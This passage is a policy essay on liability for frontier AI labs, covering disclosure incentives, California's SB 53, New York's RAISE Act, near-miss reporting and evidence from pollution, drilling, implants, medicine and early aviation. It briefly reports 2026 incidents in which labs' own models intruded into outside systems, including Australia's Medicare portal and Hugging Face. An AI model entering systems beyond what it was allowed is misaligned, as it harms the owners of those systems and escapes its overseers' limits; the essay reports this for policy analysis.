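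Jacob and Shapira call the evidence for these benefits only suggestive. Shapira, Jacob and Kaplan (2024) are more confident. They write in *An Information-Production Theory of Contract Law* that in tort the benefits often justify the higher cost of running a negligence system. The evidence also comes largely from medicine. The theory may well apply to labs, because a business that uses a lab's model can switch to a competitor, much as a patient can choose another surgeon. Strangers get less protection because they have no business to take elsewhere.

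A case can be informative without reaching a verdict. The *Chicago Tribune* won a Pulitzer Prize in 2008 for reports on dangerous baby products, which drew on testimony and documents from parents' lawsuits that had settled.

In the suits against OpenAI, plaintiffs have looked for evidence that companies knowingly released a model without enough testing. The Raines allege that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. Another complaint alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. OpenAI says its testing was thorough, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

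Labs may learn from these suits that a safety researcher's written objection can end up in a complaint. Some may respond by listening to the researcher, and others by asking staff to raise objections only by phone. Jacob and Shapira's theory therefore works best where a company has to make the records, as a hospital has to keep notes on its patients.

The public also learns less when cases settle confidentially. The defendant will pay for silence, and the plaintiff has little reason to refuse. Jacob and Shapira suggest that repeated suits over the same defect should trigger disclosure. When a fifth family sues, for example, the basic details of the four earlier cases would become public. They would not ban confidential settlements, because companies might respond by settling before anybody filed a suit.

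They would apply negligence to self-driving cars, partly because of the aftermath of a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot killed its driver. Early news reports blamed the car's cameras. Seven months later the federal regulator reported that it had found no defect, and coverage became more favourable to Tesla, though some critics thought the regulator was too close to the company. This shows that an inquiry into fault can change what the public believes. But the inquiry did not require a lawsuit, so the case supports compulsory investigations at least as well as it supports negligence.

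### The disclosures of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed intrusions by their own models in 2026, so labs do not hide everything they know. But Anthropic did so only after OpenAI had, and OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia's government about the Medicare portal. The known losses were modest, so neither disclosure clearly exposed the company to large damages. Outsiders also cannot count the incidents that labs kept quiet about or never looked for.

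No published study appears to isolate how liability affects what AI companies test or disclose. Such a study would be difficult because the leading American labs face much the same law and also worry about customers, regulators and each other.

The response to OpenAI after July may influence how open other labs are. The 15 state attorneys general (2026) asked the company in a letter of 3 August to keep its records, and said that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. The Iowa Attorney General, who led the coalition, said that the coalition had also asked the company not to punish whistleblowers and to stop the kind of test that led to the intrusion. According to Forkast, the attorneys general warned in the letter that failing to preserve evidence could lead to sanctions.

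Three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, which carries more force than a request.

The August letter makes it hard for OpenAI to claim that it didn't expect a lawsuit, though the letter is not a court order. A company that expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant records. If it deliberately destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company. But this duty covers only existing records, so it doesn't require a lab to investigate an incident or create detailed logs of its next test.

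### Duties to test and report

Lawmakers have begun to require some of this information. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large frontier lab must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The lab must confidentially send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

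A lab that decided not to look for catastrophic risks would struggle to comply with these rules. But it can still choose its own methods, including tests that are unlikely to find anything.

Labs must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. The report can be brief. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, it must include the incident's date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

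The 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the lab discovers an incident, so a lab that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. The definition of an incident is also narrow, mostly covering death, injury and events linked to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1bn of damage. The gym booking falls well outside this definition, and it is debatable whether the intrusion at Hugging Face falls within it.

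The penalty is small for companies of this size. According to a legislative analysis, the California Legislature cut the maximum from $10m to $1m while considering the bill. A lab that expected a report to lead to lawsuits costing $20m would save money by not reporting and risking the fine.

The law exempts these incident reports from California's public-records law to make reporting less risky. The state can share the reports with other parts of government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary each year. But the exemption covers only requests to the state, so a plaintiff can still sue the lab and demand the records behind a report.

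New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives labs only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred. Ramakrishnan notes that both states' laws require labs to guard against models that autonomously do what would be a serious crime if a human did it.

Staff may know about dangers that nobody wrote down. An analysis for the California State Assembly quotes a 2024 open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees complained that AI companies had "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, though legislators removed contractors from that protection.

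### Protecting people who report near misses

To encourage people in aviation to admit mistakes, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send it roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it has learned.

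The FAA can't use a report to penalise the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can record the violation, but a pilot can still avoid a fine or suspension by showing that he filed a report within ten days. The mistake must have been inadvertent and must not have involved an accident, a crime or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found him in violation in the previous five years.

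This protects individuals from their regulator but doesn't protect airlines from lawsuits by passengers. Airlines run similar programmes for their own staff, and courts have disagreed about whether injured people can obtain those reports. A federal judge in Florida gave the reports limited protection in 1997, while one in Kentucky ordered an airline to hand them over in 2008. Protection is stronger in medicine, where a 2005 federal law keeps certain hospital safety reports out of most lawsuits, though patients can still use their medical records.

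A similar rule for AI could keep a lab's report out of court without hiding the underlying facts. If a lab reported that its agent had entered another company's computers, that company could not use the report in court but could still obtain the agent's logs. It could sue about as easily as if the lab had said nothing, and more easily if it would otherwise never have learned of the intrusion. For this to work, the law would also have to require labs to keep the logs.

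Anonymity would be harder to achieve for frontier labs than for pilots. An anonymised report about a pilot could concern any of many thousands, but there are so few frontier labs that readers might well guess which one a report was about.

### Repairs after an accident

Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence is meant to keep lawsuits from discouraging repairs. Under the rule, a plaintiff can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was careless or that its product was defective or needed a warning. She can use it for other purposes, such as showing that the improvement was feasible if the company denies it.

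OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. The Raines may be able to use those controls as evidence that the earlier version was defective, but not that OpenAI was negligent. A federal court would not let them prove a defect this way, but they are suing in a California court. The state's supreme court held in 1974 that California's rule against using later safety measures as evidence doesn't apply to strict product liability. It reasoned that a mass manufacturer was unlikely to leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence out of one case. That reasoning seems right for a lab with hundreds of millions of users.

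Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question don't extend the protection to a company's investigation of an accident. A lab's update would be protected, but the analysis that led to it usually would not, even though other labs could learn more from the analysis. A lab can sometimes keep an investigation out of court by having its lawyers direct it. But it may lose that protection if it shares the results, which gives it a reason not to tell other labs what it found.

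### Making ignorance more expensive

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a lab that loses a lawsuit if it had not discovered and disclosed the harmful incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so. Suppose an incident does $1m of harm, and the victim has a 25% chance of learning of it without the lab's help. The lab pays $1m if it discloses the incident, and $250,000 on average if it keeps quiet. Silence would cost the lab more only if the law multiplied damages for undisclosed incidents by more than four.

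A lab could not escape liability under such a rule by failing to look for risks. But the rule still depends on someone suing and winning, so it does little about harm that nobody can trace.

He also suggests penalizing a lab that causes a catastrophe if it left out a precaution that a comparable lab was using and that might have prevented the catastrophe. Every lab would then have a reason to study its competitors' safeguards, including those against dangers it had not investigated itself.

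A regulator could change the lab's choice more directly by requiring the investigation in advance or sending someone independent to carry it out. In the example of the hidden flaw, a lab under a negligence rule might otherwise avoid the $1m investigation, because finding the flaw would oblige it to act. Once the lab learned of the flaw, it would face $10m of expected damages if it did nothing, with the evidence already on file, so the $2m fix would be its cheapest option.

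## What other industries show about liability and safety

Most arguments about liability for frontier labs depend on reasoning about what a sensible company would do. Economists have tested some of that reasoning in older industries, usually by comparing companies affected by a change in the law with similar ones that were not. They have found good evidence that companies take more care when they expect to pay for harm, but much less evidence on whether strict liability makes companies safer than negligence does.

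### Companies that could escape the bill

Under the federal Superfund law of 1980, a company that owned or operated a polluted site can owe the cost of cleaning it up, which averages $43m for sites on the government's priority list. If the company is a subsidiary and can't pay, the government may try to collect from its parent. For years American courts disagreed about when the parent had to pay. In some regions it had to pay if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. In others it had to pay only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud. In 1998 the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent no longer owes anything for supervising a subsidiary in the normal way, though it can still be liable if it ran the polluting plant itself.

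The ruling gave parent companies new protection in some regions and changed little in the others. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared plants in the two groups of regions, which were about equal in size. Over the next five years, plants whose parent companies had gained protection increased the toxic waste they put into the ground by 5–9% relative to the rest. They also made about 15–17% fewer waste-reducing changes to their production processes, or up to 35% fewer by some estimates.

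Several checks suggest that the ruling caused the increase. Plants without a parent company didn't change their behaviour. Air and water pollution, which Superfund seldom deals with, didn't measurably change either. The increase came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills and could realistically go bankrupt. The main weakness is that companies report their own emissions. Also, nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution, so the average hides large differences between plants.

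Output did not measurably rise, so in Shavell's terms the plants took less care but did not increase their activity level. Akey and Appel think this is because controlling ground pollution mostly requires equipment, which costs the same however much a plant produces. Similarly, a test of a frontier model costs the same whether the model has a thousand users or a billion. But the damages a lab expects to pay would grow with the number of users, so liability could still affect how widely it offers a model.

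The increase in pollution also came mainly from companies whose executives gained when the share price became more volatile, typically because they held stock options. Someone with options gains a lot if a risky decision succeeds and loses little if it fails. AI start-ups often pay their executives with options, so the same problem could arise there even if the company could afford the damages.

Texas did the opposite by making it harder for companies to escape liability. An oil or gas well that is left unsealed after it stops producing can contaminate groundwater, and a driller that went bankrupt could leave its wells for the state to seal. A 2001 law required every driller to provide a bond or insurance to cover such costs. Each driller had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, and the regulator had assigned the renewal months, so drillers couldn't choose when to comply. Boomhower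 (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could therefore measure the law's effect unusually well by comparing the output of drillers that had already complied with the output of those not yet required to.

In an ordinary year about 10% of drillers left the industry, and the requirement raised that by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points in the year it took effect. Small companies accounted for most of the increase. Among established drillers, 28% of the smallest fifth left that year, compared with 7% of the largest fifth. Output by the smallest 80% of drillers fell by about 5%, and larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

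Departing drillers abandoned about 16 wells a month before the requirement and about three a month afterwards. Relative to the number of sites they operated, abandonment fell by 65%. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25%. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrollably, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. The blowout figure is the least certain because Boomhower had only statewide totals. When he used neighbouring Louisiana to account for changes that affected both states, the estimated fall was 51%.

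Part of the improvement came from a change in who was drilling. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that insurers based premiums on a driller's finances and safety record, and that the small drillers with the worst records left the market. Large drillers broke the water rules about as often as before.

Texas oil drilling probably provides the best evidence for compulsory insurance, but that industry has thousands of companies. Texas could lose several hundred small drillers and still produce nearly as much oil. If an insurance requirement drove out one of five frontier labs, the remaining four would face noticeably less competition, and the lab that left might not be the least careful one.

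### Strict liability for toxic spills

Neither study compares strict liability with negligence. Superfund liability was strict both before and after the 1998 ruling, which changed only who had to pay. The Texas law made sure that money was available. The states' versions of Superfund come closest to a direct comparison, because some states made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up hazardous waste while others relied on weaker rules, often based on negligence.

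*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) found that strict liability reduced the number and severity of accidental releases of toxic substances. But a 2001 version of the paper (Austin and Alberini) made clear that this result depends on accounting for why states adopted strict liability.

A state's reasons for adopting strict liability can distort comparisons with other states. Suppose one state has 100 spills a year and another has 60. The first adopts strict liability because it has so many spills, and they fall to 80. A comparison of the two states would then show more spills under strict liability, even though the rule cut the first state's spills by a fifth. Economists can correct for this, but only by making assumptions about why some states changed their law and others did not.

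Alberini and Austin suggest in *On and Off the Liability Bandwagon* that some states adopted strict liability to collect from wealthy companies, and that it seemed better suited to industrial waste than to mining. States that did not adopt it may have had fewer resources for environmental problems, or may not have wanted to discourage business. A state with few inspectors might also discover fewer spills, which would make its weaker rule look safer than it was.

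An earlier study of spill records by the same economists was less encouraging. In *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, Alberini and Austin (1998) expected strict liability to make companies handle hazardous substances more carefully. In the journal version, published a year later, they reported more spills of some chemicals in states with strict liability.

This work makes it more likely than not that strict liability reduced spills, but it is too weak to settle the argument about AI. It also tests only part of that argument. Companies already knew how to store chemicals safely and only had to decide whether to spend the money, while the best case for strict liability for frontier labs concerns precautions that nobody has invented yet.

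### Passing risks to small firms

The reduction in spills varied with company size. Alberini and Austin found that smaller firms were associated with more spills in states with strict liability. They suspect that small firms, which could not pay for a serious spill anyway, had come to specialise in risky work. If a large chemical company hires a small contractor to handle its most dangerous waste, it may reduce its own liability without making anyone safer.

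Something similar seems to happen with old oil wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, found that American companies often sell wells that earn little, and that these are especially likely to go to companies with lower revenue. The wells produce about as much after the sale as comparable unsold wells, but their new owners are less likely to seal them. Sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. A company can avoid that cost by selling the well to a buyer that will be bankrupt by the time the work is due.

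Training a frontier model costs far too much for a small contractor to take over. A lab could more easily pass on risky uses of a model, for instance by licensing it to a thinly funded start-up that offers medical advice. The lab would gain from this only if the law made the start-up liable and protected the lab, which is an argument against rules that put all the responsibility on deployers.

A rule that lets victims collect everything from the lab may have a drawback. Many American states once let a plaintiff recover her whole loss from any one of several defendants, even one only partly to blame, under a rule called joint and several liability. Most states have since limited the rule, so a defendant usually pays only for its own share.

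*Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2012) found that accidental death rates fell when states reformed this rule, even though the reform reduces what the richest defendants pay and so might make companies less careful. According to the abstract, the reform can lead people who couldn't pay full damages to take more care.

Suppose a lab is 20% to blame for a $10m accident and a small deployer is 80% to blame. Under the old rule, the victim can collect the full $10m from the lab, which may then try to recover $8m from the deployer. Under the new rule, the lab owes only $2m and the victim must pursue the deployer for the rest. This gives the deployer more reason to be careful, but if it has only $1m, the victim is left $7m short.

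This result suggests that making the richest company pay does not always make people safer. It is weaker evidence about AI, because accidental deaths include everything from car crashes to falls. States also often changed the rule together with other limits on lawsuits, so it is hard to tell how many lives this change alone saved.

### Lost products and extra treatment

In the 1980s a Texas company called Vitek sold jaw implants coated with Teflon, a material made by the chemical company DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients' jaws. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and many patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont won nearly all of the cases, but defending them was expensive. Suits over silicone breast implants also worried other suppliers. Several large companies stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

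Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that an increase in liability risk for suppliers of implant materials greatly reduced innovation in medical implants but had no significant effect on patents for the materials themselves. The suppliers could keep inventing plastics and sell them for other uses, while implant makers struggled without those materials. Congress gave the suppliers some protection in 1998.

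Of all the industries studied, implant suppliers are the closest parallel to a frontier lab that supplies a model to other businesses. DuPont earned so little from implants that a few lawsuits made the market unattractive. A lab wouldn't stop supplying models, which is its main business, but it might forbid their use in medicine if medical customers brought in little money and many claims. Ramakrishnan fears this kind of response to strict liability. But the implant suppliers withdrew even though they were winning in court, so a negligence rule might not have reassured them. They needed to know that judges would dismiss such suits early.

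A drop in new implants is not necessarily a loss, since some of those never made might have been as bad as Vitek's. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study of lawsuits over medical devices, Galasso and Luo found fewer new products in the types of device that attracted lawsuits. Other types were not affected, and the companies' patenting did not slow. The devices they developed also seemed to become safer. This is some of the only evidence that liability can influence what companies invent as well as how carefully they use what they already have. If frontier labs responded in the same way, they would put more of their research into safety, as Weil hopes.

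Liability can also lead to precautions that aren't worth their cost. Doctors are said to order extra tests and treatment for fear of lawsuits, but this is hard to measure. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* explains that few places let some patients sue but not other, similar patients. The American military is one. For many years, active-duty soldiers couldn't sue over treatment in a military hospital, but their families could, and so could soldiers who went to civilian hospitals.

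Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences and the closure of some military hospitals, which forced patients to go elsewhere, to estimate the effect of immunity from lawsuits. They found "suggestive evidence" that immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The threat of lawsuits therefore seems to have led doctors to provide some treatment that did patients little good.

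American doctors are generally liable only for negligence, so the extra spending suggests that they are unsure how much care a court would require. Labs could be just as unsure. A negligence rule may therefore discourage useful answers from a model more than its defenders hope, particularly while the standard of care for labs remains vague.

Evidence from military doctors doesn't establish that immunity is harmless, because they still answer to their superiors and can lose their licences. A study of average outcomes could also easily miss an injury that affects one patient in 50,000, and frontier labs' rarest failures may be the ones that matter most.

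### Early aviation

Courts and legislatures have had to choose liability rules for new and frightening technologies before. In 1822 a New York court heard the case of a balloonist who had landed in someone's vegetable garden. A crowd ran in after him and trampled the crops. The court made him pay for the crowd's damage as well as the balloon's, because a descending balloon was bound to attract a crowd.

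In 1922, the body that drafts model laws for American states proposed that an aircraft's owner should pay for any harm it did to people or property on the ground, even if nobody had been careless. About twenty states adopted this rule. It did not cover passengers because, unlike the people below, they had chosen to fly. In 1938 the American Law Institute took a similar view in its summary of tort law, reasoning that even a well-built and carefully flown aircraft might crash.

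By then flying was becoming much safer. The drafters withdrew their model law in 1943, and over the following decades most states went back to negligence. In 1987, Washington's supreme court held that the owner of a Seattle garage hit by an aircraft had to prove that somebody had been careless. The court found that only six states still had the strict rule.

Strict liability did not stop American aviation from growing quickly in the 1920s and 1930s, and most states dropped the rule once its justification had weakened. This is some reassurance for people who worry that an early rule will last too long, although some states took several decades to drop it and a few never did.

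It is much harder to say whether the rule made flying safer. The federal government began licensing pilots and inspecting aircraft in 1926, and engines were improving at the same time. Damage on the ground was also a small part of the losses from most crashes, so airlines had stronger reasons to avoid crashing, including the lives of their passengers and crews.

Britain kept its strict liability rule. Since 1920, landowners there have been unable to sue merely because an aircraft flies over their property at a reasonable height, but they can recover for damage without proving negligence. Australia has a strict rule too. Both countries have large aviation industries, so a mature industry can evidently operate under strict liability for damage to strangers. The British law was also a bargain in which the industry gained protection from one kind of lawsuit and accepted stricter liability for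 another.

American courts gave up strict liability for aircraft partly because flying had become common and partly because it had become safe, which happened at about the same time. Frontier models may become common before they become safe. Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots within a few years, while researchers still cannot reliably predict or control what the most capable models will do. A court that treated common use as a sign of safety could therefore abandon strict liability for AI too early, or never adopt it.

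Negligence also worked better for aircraft once crashes became rare and investigators understood them, because courts could then often let juries infer carelessness from a crash. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would need a similar understanding of AI models.

### From drillers and doctors to frontier labs

Frontier labs are much richer than the companies that responded most to changes in liability. In Texas, large drillers hardly changed their behaviour, presumably because they already expected to pay for the damage they did. The leading labs are in the same position as those large drillers for ordinary accidents, so forcing them to buy insurance would probably do little. But in a disaster costing $1tn, even the largest lab would have as little to lose, relative to the harm, as a small driller with a leaking well.

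The comparison with small drillers is limited, though, because everyone in the oil industry knows that a well will need sealing and roughly what the work costs. None of these studies shows how companies respond to liability for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

Labs also change faster than chemical plants. Akey and Appel measured pollution over five years, during which a plant might replace some of its equipment. A frontier lab may release a dozen generations of models in that time, so a court will usually rule on a model that the lab has already replaced. But a lab can alter a hosted model within days, so it may respond to a clear rule more quickly than a factory could.

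The evidence that liability discourages useful products probably applies to labs more directly than the evidence that it improves safety. Implant suppliers and frontier labs both sell general-purpose products to businesses that know more about each use than the seller does, and both can stop serving the least profitable uses. The safety studies mostly cover spills and leaks, which have known causes and which inspectors can count. Many of the harms people fear from AI are harder to detect and trace, so liability might improve safety less than it did in those industries while still discouraging useful products.

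Nobody appears to have published a similar study of AI companies, and the same methods would be hard to apply to them. Economists can compare a chemical plant in Ohio with one in a state that has a different law. But an AI lab usually offers the same model in every state, so any extra safety training that one state's law encourages will reach users in all of them.

The EU's new product liability rules may give researchers a better opportunity to study the effects of liability, because they could compare the features that labs offer in Europe and elsewhere before and after the rules begin to apply. They would learn more about the products labs withhold than about safety, because a lab that makes a model safer for Europeans will probably make the same changes for everyone else.
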